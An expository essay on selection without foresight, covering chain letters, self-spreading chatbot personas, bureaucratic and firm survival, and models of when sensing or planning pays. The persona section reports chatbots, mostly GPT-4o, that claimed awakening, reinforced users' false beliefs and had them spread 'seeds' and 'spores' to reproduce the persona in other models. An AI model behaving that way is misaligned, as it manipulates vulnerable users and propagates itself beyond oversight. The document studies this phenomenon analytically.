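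Selection can act on messages even when people design them on purpose. Adamic and colleagues call this deliberate design a critical difference from genetic mutation, which is blind. VanArsdale agrees that most successful changes to chain letters began as deliberate innovations, though some began as errors. The demand for 24 copies, for instance, may have come from a deadline of 24 hours. By VanArsdale's estimate, people introduce thousands of major innovations every year and very few increase circulation, often for reasons that their writers probably did not anticipate. Price's equation applies to these innovations just as it does to blind mutations. If writers could reliably predict what would spread, their foresight would explain the letters and selection would add little to the explanation, but the high failure rate suggests that they could not.

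### Readers' goals

Whoever wrote a chain letter may have had a goal, such as money or a joke, but the text has no mechanism for predicting or ranking anything. Its spread still depends more on planning than a virus's does. A bacterium copies the virus Qβ through chemistry, without expecting anything to follow, whereas a chain letter's threat works only on a reader who can imagine what might happen after throwing the letter away and wants to avoid it. Most of the machinery of a goal-directed agent is therefore in the reader, who has the preferences and acts on the letter's false prediction about the consequences of copying.

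These preferences need not be selfish. One Facebook meme was an alert about a kidnapped girl, which people presumably copied to help find her. As it circulated, the car and number plate stayed the same, but the place of the kidnapping changed from Kentucky to Canada. The number of copies depended on whether readers believed the story, and its truth made no difference unless they checked. In the terms used here, such a text shows self-interest in effect, because it uses people's time and crowds out other messages, although it has no motive.

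Readers can often see through this and copy the text anyway. The *Chain Letters Home Page* quotes a recipient who had kept a letter taped to the wall for ten years, estimated that complying would cost about $20, and felt as if an overdue bill had arrived. Enough people felt the same for chain letters to number in the billions. Paper luck letters almost disappeared after 2000, and VanArsdale collected the last one in 2008. There are as many people as ever who could copy them, but they now have other things to copy and other ways to do it.

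### Personas that spread through chatbot users

In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described a possible new kind of self-spreading text involving personas, the characters that a chatbot adopts in conversation. Users, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name. Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas because many of them wrote about spirals and recursion in similar quasi-religious language.

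Lopez pieced together a typical timeline from many cases. In April 2025 a user announces the awakening. In May the user posts manifestos on Reddit that the chatbot mostly wrote, and drops earlier interests. By June the user and chatbot have a project, which often includes spreading "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some users also save "spores", longer files that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona.

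Lopez gathered the cases by hand, reading through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. This is a reasonable way to discover that such personas exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because it misses people who talked to one privately and never posted about it. Leaving those people out also makes the personas look better at getting people to post than they are. Lopez names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these remain impressions because there was no comparison group of ordinary users.

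GPT-4o's dominance among the cases may partly reflect how widely it was used. Lopez cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would account for about two-thirds of ChatGPT cases even if all the company's models were equally prone to the behaviour. Lopez says the real share is much higher and that the vast majority of cases involve GPT-4o, but often had to infer the model from circumstantial evidence.

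Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks most of the cases qualify. An early commenter objected that users who believe a conscious being is in trouble have a good reason to spread its messages. Leaving out that belief, the commenter argued, would be like explaining Christianity as a kind of text that infects people. Lopez replied that the users' motives do not settle whether the persona is parasitic, and that many also enjoyed feeling specially chosen. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a text that spreads by appealing to kindness is still spreading, as the kidnapping alert did, and an explanation of how it spreads has to include what its readers believe.

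### The text pattern as the replicator

It is not obvious what is being copied in these cases. In the February 2026 essay *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argued that it is the underlying pattern of text, which can exist in both chatbots and people. He described the persona as more like a symptom of the pattern in a model, as enthusiasm is in a user.

A persona's intentions can differ from the effects of the pattern it belongs to. Suppose one seed produces a persona that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence and asks its user to help others like it, while another produces an equally kind persona that asks for nothing. The first will leave more copies, whatever happens to its users. A sincerely kind persona can therefore belong to a pattern that selection has shaped for harmful spread. Its sincerity might even help the pattern spread, since there would be no deception to detect. Personas that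 appear to suffer, or really do, could spread more easily for the same reason.

In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it reaches the next one. Douglas identifies four routes for personas and makes a prediction for each:

| Route | How the pattern spreads | Predicted harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | The same person returns to the persona for weeks or months | Low, because the user has to remain well enough to come back |
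| Posting online | The user puts seeds and manifestos where other people find them | Higher, because the user has to function only long enough to post |
| Training data | Companies train later models on the posted text | Potentially highest, because the user is not needed once the text is online |
| Exchange between AI systems | Models pass messages directly to one another | Uncertain, because nothing selects for sparing humans |

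A pattern that does well on one route should do worse on the others, so Douglas expects strains to specialise. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, with the same behaviour, imagery and kind of user, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that use several routes at once would count against the whole parasitic approach. Many of the pairs Lopez described in 2025 did use several, posting seeds, saving spores and writing manifestos for future training data, though specialisation might not have had time to develop.

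The test is now due, but uniformity among the personas would be hard to interpret. Douglas concedes that ten months may not allow enough generations if the affected population is small. A variant that leaves 20% more copies per generation than its rivals, like the improved letter in VanArsdale's calculation, needs about 38 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. That takes nine months if a generation lasts a week, and a year and a half if it lasts two weeks. Strong selection can also produce uniformity, as it did when the descendants of the "It Works" chain letter eliminated their rivals within a few years. Uniformity would count against selection only if the personas had become alike without descending from a common seed.

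### One model or many texts

A rival explanation is that the personas resemble one another because one model's training produced them all. A commenter on Douglas's essay suggested how this could happen. Vaguely spiritual prose is common in training data, and a certain kind of user finds it absorbing. If a company trains a model on signs of user engagement, the model could learn to produce this prose whenever a conversation leans that way, and later to steer such users towards it. Similar personas could then appear without any text passing from one user to another.

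Much of Lopez's evidence fits this account. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but there were almost no cases before January 2025, and the sharp rise in early April followed an update on 27 March. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model to adopt such personas without prompting. Users were upset to find their private revelations in other people's posts and suspected theft, which suggests that the same themes had arisen separately. The personas may resemble one another because of the model that generates them, which is Sperber's objection with a chatbot in place of a human mind.

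The cases also became less frequent after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. This decline fits both explanations, because a parasite also becomes less common when it loses its best host. The retirement was not a clean experiment either, since OpenAI restored the model within days, after a campaign by its users, and Lopez was still finding new cases afterwards.

Some seeds worked on GPT-5, and users moved established personas to other companies' models, which shows that text can carry a persona from one conversation to another. This supports copying but doesn't show selection, which requires some seeds to leave more descendants than others because of what they contain. The most likely reading of the evidence from 2025 is that GPT-4o's training started most of the cases and copying extended some of them.

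Researchers could trace seeds the way they trace chain letters, by looking for distinctive details that get copied. Spirals and alchemical symbols are poor evidence of descent if GPT-4o produces them unprompted. An invented name or an unusual typing error that recurred across seeds would be good evidence, as "51 days" is for the letters. Researchers could then count each version's descendants, as Adamic and colleagues did on Facebook, or copy seeds under controlled conditions, as others have done with different prompts.

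Douglas also notes a further difference from chain letters, which the count would have to allow for. Unlike a photocopier, a chatbot can improve what it copies by writing several new seeds, considering which is most likely to work and giving that one to its user. The pattern of text would still have no goal, but a system that can plan would be producing its variants.

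## Bureaucracies that last and grow

A bureaucracy can outlive everyone who works in it and sometimes keeps growing after its original work has shrunk. This can make it look like a replicator, or like an agent with an interest in its own survival. Unlike a virus or a chain letter, it consists of people who can plan, so it is hard to tell their goals apart from any goal the organisation itself might have.

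### Parkinson's Admiralty

In *Parkinson's Law* (1955), an essay for *The Economist*, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson compared the size of the Royal Navy with that of the Admiralty, the government department that ran it:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
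| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson's explanation was that officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and that they make work for one another. He imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. Resigning would mean losing a pension, and a colleague who shared the work would compete for A's next promotion. So A asks for two assistants, because one alone would soon be almost an equal. When the assistants also complain of overwork, each gets two more, and seven people now do what one did before. All seven are busy, since an incoming letter, for example, goes from desk to desk collecting drafts and amendments until A deletes most of the changes and sends the reply that A would have written alone.

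The essay is a satire. Parkinson claimed that peacetime staff numbers always grow by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year, regardless of the amount of work. His formula adds a number of years to a quantity made up of staff and hours, which is meaningless. It then divides by the number of units the department administers, so it breaks down for a department with nothing to administer, although Parkinson said the Admiralty's officials would have multiplied just as fast with no sailors. But a columnist in The Spectator (1958) thought Parkinson had a serious purpose behind the clowning, and the figures do need an explanation.

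Thirty years earlier, in a statement recorded in Hansard (1925), the record of Parliament, the Admiralty had defended the rise in its headquarters staff from 2,072 in 1914 to 3,328. The navy had switched from Welsh coal to oil, most of it foreign, and now ran its own tankers and fuelling stations. Its list of stores had grown from 33,000 items to 76,000. In the accounts department, 97 of the 243 additional staff dealt with a new marriage allowance and with payments that were now weekly instead of monthly.

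Other items in the statement support Parkinson. Closer Treasury control meant more correspondence, a larger naval staff meant more civilian staff in other departments, and the extra buildings that housed all these people needed more messengers and cleaners. Officials were evidently making some work for one another, but much of the new work came from outside. Nor was growth automatic. According to Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*, the headquarters had 3,195 staff in October 1927, 4% fewer than two years before. (Parkinson's higher figure for 1928 may cover different categories.)

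### How long agencies live

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked which of the agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only about 15% had disappeared.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Lewis studied the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. Of these 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997, which is 59%, although the article prints 62%.

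Politics explained many of the endings. Lewis estimated each agency's hazard rate, its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since an agency's defenders then had less power to block its abolition. Agencies that Congress had set up by law were about half as likely to end as those created by an executive order or similar act.

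Much of the disagreement with Kaufman probably comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman's method misses every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. It also starts from a list made on a single date, which contains too many durable agencies. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year, of which five last exactly ten years and five last forever. After 50 years it has 250 permanent agencies and 50 temporary ones. Only 17% of those 300 will be gone half a century later, even though half of the agencies founded are short-lived. Lewis avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation.

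The two studies also defined death differently. According to Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies whose name, location and functions had all changed, even if the staff stayed. In 1949, for example, the independent US National Archives became the National Archives and Records Service within the General Services Administration and took on more duties. Lewis treats this as a new agency, but Kuipers and colleagues treat it as the old one because it kept the same head, staff and building.

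Lewis suspected that Kaufman's focus on executive departments mattered too, because agencies inside them might be safer than independent ones. Kuipers and colleagues found the reverse in a later version of Lewis's data, where about 35% of the independent agencies had ended, compared with about 65% of the others.

### Budget-seeking officials and inert organisations

Agencies might grow because of what their members want. The economist William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), assumed that officials seek the largest possible budget because salary, reputation and power tend to rise with it. The politicians who fund an agency know roughly what its services are worth to them, but only the agency knows what those services cost. It can therefore offer a single package of services for a single total budget, and the politicians will accept as long as the package seems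 worth the price.

Suppose a coastguard's first patrol is worth 10 to the politicians, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, and each patrol costs 6. The politicians would do best to stop at the fifth, which is worth what it costs. But nine patrols together are worth 54 and cost 54, so the coastguard can ask for nine and still get its budget approved. The last four cost more than they are worth, and that loss cancels everything the politicians gained from the earlier ones. In this explanation growth is deliberate, though the officials want it for their own benefit and need not care whether the agency outlives them.

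The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a theory of organisational survival that doesn't depend on anybody's goals. As Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, the theory holds that organisations find it hard to change their core activities in time to do any good. Reorganising is expensive and provokes resistance, leaders know too little to design the right change, and circumstances have often changed again before the reform takes effect. Customers and politicians also prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, which is easier for an organisation that keeps doing the same things. Inert organisations therefore tend to survive, and populations of organisations change mainly because new ones replace old ones. Self-preservation would be only an as-if goal that an observer might attribute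 to an inert agency. The theory also doesn't explain growth, since an organisation can be inert at any size.

Boin and colleagues tested the theory on 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 74 had ended by the close of the period. They used changes in an agency's official mission as a sign of adaptation. Overall, whether an agency changed its mission made no significant difference to its survival, but the timing of a change did. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before a new law affected them had about seven times the usual hazard of ending, while those that changed it two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual hazard.

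This pattern may mean that foresight is dangerous for an agency, or that agencies already in trouble rewrite their missions because their leaders expect a hostile law. In the second case, the trouble causes both the rewriting and the death. Boin and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they did not measure how much political support each agency had.

Members' goals and selection can also work together. In the same data, agencies in the lowest quarter by budget had about three times the hazard of the others. If a large budget protects an agency, officials who seek one for the sake of their salaries will help the agency last, whether or not they intend to. However, Lewis found no clear benefit from size, using the cruder measure of whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget.

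### Firms that succeed without maximising profit

Economists have had a similar argument about firms. Textbooks usually assume that firms maximise profit, but when the future is uncertain, nobody can know which choice will be most profitable. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could do without this assumption. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it did, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors.

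Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long all the traffic is on that road, and an observer might call those travellers foresighted, although they were merely lucky. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, without any traveller having changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing the travellers' motives.

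Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen will remain after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by chance, and we cannot tell without knowing how many similar firms started when it did.

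Milton Friedman went further than Alchian and argued that market selection justifies treating firms as if they maximised their expected returns. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which this is false. Each firm has a reserve of capital, makes random gains and losses, pays its investors, and goes bankrupt if the reserve runs out. Investors prefer to be paid sooner, and each addition to the reserve earns less than the one before. A manager who maximises the value of the payouts will therefore let the reserve grow only to a certain level and pay out everything above it. Since the reserve never exceeds that level, a run of losses long enough to bankrupt the firm is certain to come eventually.

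A manager who steadily pays out less than the firm earns on average gives investors a lower return, but the firm's reserve can keep growing and the firm may never fail. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically none of those that survive for a very long time maximised profit. So in this model, selection produces firms that act as if their goal were closer to staying solvent than to making as much money as possible. This result is not evidence against planning, because a manager who planned for the firm's survival would also keep a large reserve.

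### How much organisations inherit

Alchian's travellers leave no descendants and don't learn routes from one another, so the lack of petrol sorts them only once, and no further selection builds on the result. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that corporations are in much the same position. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a new company may not resemble its parent very closely. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leading people, who can't be copied into a new company.

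Poor copying limits how far selection can raise a trait, because features lost between parent and offspring cancel part of the gain. The second term of the Price equation captures this loss. Suppose selection among parent firms raises some trait by one point each generation, but new firms keep only half of their parents' advantage over the original average. The first generation of offspring is half a point ahead and the second is three-quarters of a point ahead, but no generation of offspring ever gets more than one point ahead. If new firms keep 90% of the advantage, the limit is nine points, and with perfect copying there is no limit.

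DNA is copied almost perfectly, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Even so, by Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and a complex organ needs many such genes, some of which are useful only once others are common. Corporations have had perhaps ten generations, so their complicated features must come mostly from the people who designed them. Bankruptcy then removes some of the bad designs. If half of all firms fail, a firm's survival provides one bit of information about which features work, but specifying a complex feature takes hundreds of bits.

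Yudkowsky accepted that corporations are selected and objected only to the claim that selection builds complex adaptations in them. A commenter on the essay pointed out that one round of selection can have large effects when it only has to favour something that already exists. Lewis's agencies may be an example. If agencies with a basis in law end half as often as the rest, they will become more common among the survivors, even though selection did not create the legal basis and no agency passed it on to another.

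Another commenter noted that corporations copy successful ideas from one another without reproducing themselves. In that case, the idea is the replicator and the corporation is its host. A written procedure can pass between firms more accurately than a founder's personality can. A third commenter doubted that procedures spread this way often, since few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control in the decades after the 1930s. A procedure can also spread without benefiting the firms that adopt it.

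### Lasting, growing and being copied

An organisation that lasts or grows has not necessarily reproduced. The Admiralty's staff rose by 78%, but it remained a single organisation. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions, so the old agency left one successor. Selection can act on differences in survival among such agencies, but agencies that never leave more than one successor each cannot multiply. A franchise chain comes closer to replication, because every branch works from the same manual. But its managers decide which branches to open and close, so this is closer to breeder selection than to ecosystem selection.

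If anything in Parkinson's essay replicates, it is the official post. Each post leads to two more, whose holders also want assistants, and the Admiralty is the host that pays for them. But Parkinson's posts all behave alike. For selection to occur, some kinds of post would have to produce more new posts than others and pass on whatever made the difference.

Having goal-directed officials does not make the Admiralty a goal-directed agent either. Official A plans, comparing three ways of dealing with overwork and picking the one with the best prospects. But nobody compares a department in which one person answers a letter with a department in which seven do. The department grows because of many separate plans, none of which aimed at that growth. Alchian made a similar point about markets, arguing that because people's forecasts differ when the future is uncertain, investors who have all thought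 carefully may together make the same range of choices as investors tossing coins.

An organisation can still be a goal-directed agent if it has procedures for predicting and ranking outcomes. Suppose a naval board has its engineers estimate how three cruiser designs would perform, ranks the results and orders the best one. If a new torpedo would sink ships of that design, the board can change its choice before losing one, and it could keep working this way after all its members had retired. The board would then be an agent in choosing cruisers, even if no one had ever considered how many clerks it should employ.

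## Mathematical models of when choosing pays for its cost

A navy that has its engineers compare three cruiser designs pays for the comparison even if it chooses the design it would have picked anyway. Choosing uses an animal's resources too. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the insect's energy, according to *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024). A simple model shows how great a burden the machinery for choosing can be before selection disfavors it.

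### Sensing against a fixed form

Suppose the environment in each generation is in state A (say, a wet year) with probability p and otherwise in state B (a dry year). A fixed type suited to A leaves 2 offspring per individual in A and 0.5 in B. A sensing type detects the state early in life and always develops the form that suits it. It would leave 2 offspring per individual in either state, but sensing reduces this by a fraction c, to 2(1 − c).

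Populations grow by multiplication, so a bad year lowers long-run growth more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. With p = 0.9, the fixed type averages 1.85 offspring a year. Over ten typical years, nine wet and one dry, it multiplies by 2⁹ × 0.5 = 256, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 1.74 every year. A sensing type that loses 10% of its offspring leaves only 1.8 a year, but it multiplies by 357 over the same ten years.

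In general, the fixed type grows in the long run by a factor of 2^p × 0.5^(1−p) per generation, which simplifies to 2^(2p−1). Sensing wins if 2(1 − c) is larger than this, that is, if

c < 1 − 4^−(1−p)

At p = 0.99, sensing is worth having only if it reduces the number of offspring by less than about 1.4%. The limit rises to 12.9% at p = 0.9 and to 50% at p = 0.5. The blowfly's retina uses 8% of the animal's energy. If, as a crude conversion, losing that much energy reduced an animal's offspring by 8%, such a sensor would be worth having only where the rarer state occurred in more than about 6% of generations.

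These figures assume that every individual faces the same state in the same year. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) calls this aggregate risk and gives drought as an example. Predation is closer to what the paper calls idiosyncratic risk, because it strikes individuals separately. If the state varied independently between individuals, every year some members of the fixed type would be in state A, and the ordinary average would be the right measure. The limit at p = 0.9 would then fall from 12.9% to 7.5%.

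### Mixing forms without sensing

A type can also protect itself against bad years without sensing the state. At p = 0.5 the fixed type does not grow, because a good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Suppose another type splits its offspring evenly between a form suited to A and a form suited to B, each of which leaves 2 offspring in its own state and 0.5 in the other. In either state the average is (2 + 0.5) / 2, so the type grows by a factor of 1.25 every generation. A sensing type then has to beat 1.25 instead of 1, which lowers the highest cost at which sensing is worthwhile from 50% to 37.5%.

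Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a paper also titled *The fitness value of information*, describe desert plants that live for a single season and get one chance to reproduce. Some of their seeds stay in the ground for a year or more, so one drought cannot kill all of a plant's offspring. But every seed that germinates in a drought year still dies without reproducing.

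Mixing helps only when neither state is too rare. In the example, the best share of offspring to give the A form is (5p − 1)/3, which is zero at p = 0.2 and one at p = 0.8. Between those values, some mixture beats both fixed types. At p = 0.7, the best mixture is five A forms to one B form, but it lowers the limit on the cost of sensing only from 34% to 32%. At 0.9 and 0.99, no mixture beats the fixed type, so the earlier limits still apply.

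### What a cue is worth

Few cues reveal the state of the environment perfectly. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of information as the greatest loss of fitness that selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect a cue and respond to it. This value equals the highest long-run logarithmic growth rate that any strategy can reach with the cue, minus the highest that any strategy can reach without it.

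They compare this value with a quantity from communication theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of the environment is

H = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

where p(e) is the probability of state e. It is 1 bit when two states are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9. The mutual information between a cue and the environment is the average amount by which seeing the cue reduces this uncertainty.

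The number of bits in a cue does not always measure how much it helps an animal reproduce. As Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out, knowing the time of sunrise on Mars gives an animal as many bits as knowing it on Earth. But mutual information equals the growth a cue adds if, in the example, the wrong form leaves no offspring at all. Any fixed type then dies out in the first year that does not suit it. The best strategy is to give each form a share of offspring equal to the probability of its state, whatever the number of offspring at stake. Its growth rate is lower than that of perfect matching by exactly H. A cue that removes some of this uncertainty raises the growth rate by exactly the amount of uncertainty removed.

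When the wrong form can survive, mistakes cost less and a cue may be worth less than the information in it. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that it can never be worth more, under their assumptions. For the original example at p = 0.5, the values are:

| How often the cue is right | Information (bits) | Gain in growth (doublings per generation) | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
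| 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 12.3% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 28.2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 37.5% |

At 75% the two measures agree because the best response to the cue is still a mixture. At 90% it is better to follow the cue every time, so part of the information goes unused. The last half-bit also adds much less growth than the first. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) reports the same diminishing returns in a related model, where each further bit is worth less than the one before but always worth something. That holds only before subtracting the growth lost to collecting the information. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, argue that an organism may do better without the information once that loss is counted.

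The upper bound assumes that each year's state is independent of the last, that all individuals face the same state, and that they all see the same cue. If each individual instead read a 75% cue separately and made its own errors, a quarter of the population would develop the wrong form every year, which amounts to accidental bet-hedging. The type would grow by 1.625 per generation and could bear a cost of 23.1% instead of 12.3%, so the cue would be worth more to the type than the information that any one individual gets from it.

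### Random switching when conditions last

Conditions often persist for many generations. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler, whose work Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues cite, analyzed a large population of genetically identical cells in an environment that changes from time to time. Each cell inherits its parent's form but can switch to another. In a sensing population, cells switch to the right form soon after a change, but the sensors slow growth by an amount c at all times. In a random population, every cell has a small, constant chance of switching at any moment, regardless of the environment.

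Random switching has two costs. Some cells are always leaving the right form for a wrong one, and after each change the population must wait for the few cells that happen to match the new state to multiply. More switching shortens the wait but wastes more cells. With two states, the best compromise is a switching rate of one divided by the average time that a state lasts. Sensing beats this optimum if

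c < (1/τ) [1 + ln(Dτ/2) − ln(1 + D/R) + I]

Here τ is the average duration of a state, D is the difference in growth rate between the right form and a wrong one, R is the rate at which sensing cells respond, and I is the uncertainty about which state will come next. Kussell and Leibler assumed that each state lasts long enough for the population to settle into a stable mixture. This version of the formula also assumes that all states last equally long on average and all wrong forms are equally bad.

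With the offspring numbers used above, two states and an almost instant response, sensing is worth up to about 25% of offspring if each state lasts ten generations. The limit falls to 5% for a hundred generations and to less than 1% for a thousand, because a cell has to maintain its sensors in every generation but they help only when the state changes. Sensors are worth more when the sequence of states is less predictable. With 21 states lasting a hundred generations each, and each of the other 20 equally likely to come next, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%.

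Bacteria appear to use both methods. They have sensors for nutrients that come and go within tens of generations. Antibiotics may be much rarer in the wild, and a few *E. coli* cells switch at random to a slow-growing form that is harder for the drugs to kill. Experiments have found no sign that these cells detect the drug first. A population with well-tuned switching rates behaves as if it had estimated how long conditions last, but selection rather than prediction tunes the rates, as with the phage phi3T.

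### From sensing to planning

An organism that senses is still only responding to cues. With one yes-or-no cue, it needs two inherited rules, one for each reading. Each further cue doubles the number of situations, so a table with a separate response for every combination of 20 cues needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. With 40 cues, it needs about a trillion. If each entry is a yes-or-no response, one letter of DNA can store two entries, and the 40-cue table would be about 180 times as long as the human genome.

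A table of responses is hard to evolve as well as to store, because selection can correct an entry only after some organisms have met the situation it covers. If all members of a population faced the same situation in each generation, the population would need more than a million generations to meet every combination of 20 cues. A planner can use its model of the world to work out a response to a new combination, so it doesn't need an entry for each one.

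A small extension of the example gives the price worth paying for this. Let n be the share of generations that bring a situation for which the table has the wrong response, q the chance that a planner gets such a situation right, and r the fraction of offspring left after a wrong response. If the two types do equally well in all other generations, planning beats the table when its cost is below

1 − r^(nq)

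In the original example, a wrong response cuts offspring from 2 to 0.5, so r is 0.25. If one generation in ten is new in this sense and the planner always responds correctly, planning is worth up to 12.9% of offspring, the same as perfect sensing at p = 0.9. A planner that is right only half the time is worth 6.7%. If a mistake reduces offspring by only a tenth, that less accurate planner is worth about 0.5%, which might not make up for the offspring lost to maintaining a brain. Planning is therefore worthwhile when there are many new situations in which mistakes greatly reduce offspring, and the planner's model is good enough to help.

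Comparing planning with a complete table overstates planning's advantage, because selection can often find a simpler rule. "Flee if any of these 20 alarms goes off" covers all 1,048,576 combinations. A large table is necessary only when the right response depends on how the cues combine, and even then a formula might give the right response without predicting outcomes. Planning has a clearer advantage when needs change as well as surroundings. Without planning, an organism with five needs would have to inherit five such tables, whereas a planner can use the same model of the world for all five and change only its ranking of outcomes.

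### The environmental complexity thesis

Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, generalised the link between varied conditions and flexible behaviour into the "environmental complexity thesis", which holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. The running example fits this thesis in a small way, because sensing is worth most at p = 0.5, where the environment is most varied. *The signal detection model*, a later chapter of the same book, allows flexibility to have its own penalty and lets organisms improve the reliability of the cues they use.

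Turner and colleagues examined both features in a model of prey such as jellyfish. The ancestral type behaves as if a predator were always near, which is safe but uses a lot of energy. A mutant flees only when a cue exceeds some threshold, and sharper senses are a greater burden to it. They measure complexity by dividing the loss from fleeing needlessly by the loss from missing a predator, with each weighted by how often it could happen. A ratio near 1 means that both errors matter, and a ratio near 0 means that only missing a predator does. Sensing spreads most easily when the ratio is near 1, as the thesis predicts. At lower ratios, a mutant with poor senses can still succeed if it is biased towards fleeing, because it then rarely misses a predator.

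When predators become deadlier and the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.43, selection can either remove cognition or build it up, depending on what evolved earlier. If the population's senses are still crude, they miss too many predators, and the type that always flees takes over again. If the senses are already good, selection improves them further because each remaining miss now does more harm. In this model, complexity helps sensing get started, but a simpler environment can then improve it further.

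Other objections concern origins. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, think the thesis may be poorly suited to explaining how animals came to have bodies that can sense and move as a unit. Because selection cannot build a brain structure for abilities that will appear only in later species, Barron and colleagues look for immediate benefits such as efficiency and robustness. Nerve nets, for example, may have spread because they coordinated a large body faster than chemical signals could. On this account, the loops in insect brains that support simple prediction need not have evolved for prediction, and the value of planning would better explain why the ability lasted than how it began.

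In *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) still sees value in the thesis but says it was a mistake to place it firmly among theories that explain organisms by their surroundings instead of their internal organisation. The thesis is also hard to test. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) applies it to bacteria, where species from more complex surroundings tend to have more signalling proteins, but notes that the number of these proteins is not always a reliable guide to how complex behaviour is.

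### Deception, beliefs and preferences

In the models so far, cues are unreliable only by chance. Sterelny (2003), in *Thought in a hostile world*, argued that thought evolved largely because other organisms make cues misleading. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out the argument in stages. The simplest control system connects one cue to one response, as when a cockroach runs from a puff of air. This takes few resources and works well where the cue reliably goes with danger. It fails in what Sterelny calls a hostile environment, where predators and parasites exploit the connection between cue and response. For example, some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond.

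One defence is to combine several cues. Reed warblers, which cuckoos parasitise, judge an egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. Another is to have several possible responses to the same situation. An animal that detects a predator might flee, approach it or just stay alert. An animal with both features has an internal state that tracks something in the world but isn't tied to any particular action. Sterelny counts such states as belief-like, and predicts that selection will favour them where the benefits of finer control outweigh its disadvantages.

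*Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* finds a base-rate fallacy in the most general form of this argument, at least where behaviour is tightly linked to what the animal tracks. To illustrate with the running example, suppose p is 0.99 and a free cue is right 90% of the time. When the cue indicates B, the state is B in only one case in twelve, because false alarms from the many A years outnumber correct warnings. The best response is still to develop the A form, so the cue is worth nothing even though it is fairly reliable. The paper concludes that Sterelny's account can be defended where the link to behaviour is looser, given a suitable model and notion of reliability.

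Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, questions the test for belief-like states. A monkey that hides from a nearby eagle but only watches a distant one may have two more specific perceptions, each with its own fixed response. Papineau would instead ask whether the same perception leads to different actions when the animal wants different things. An animal passes if it climbs a fruit tree when hungry but rests in its shade when hot. Frogs probably fail, because they use separate visual pathways for catching prey and avoiding obstacles. This test is closer to the definition of a goal-directed agent used here, since it requires information that can serve more than one goal.

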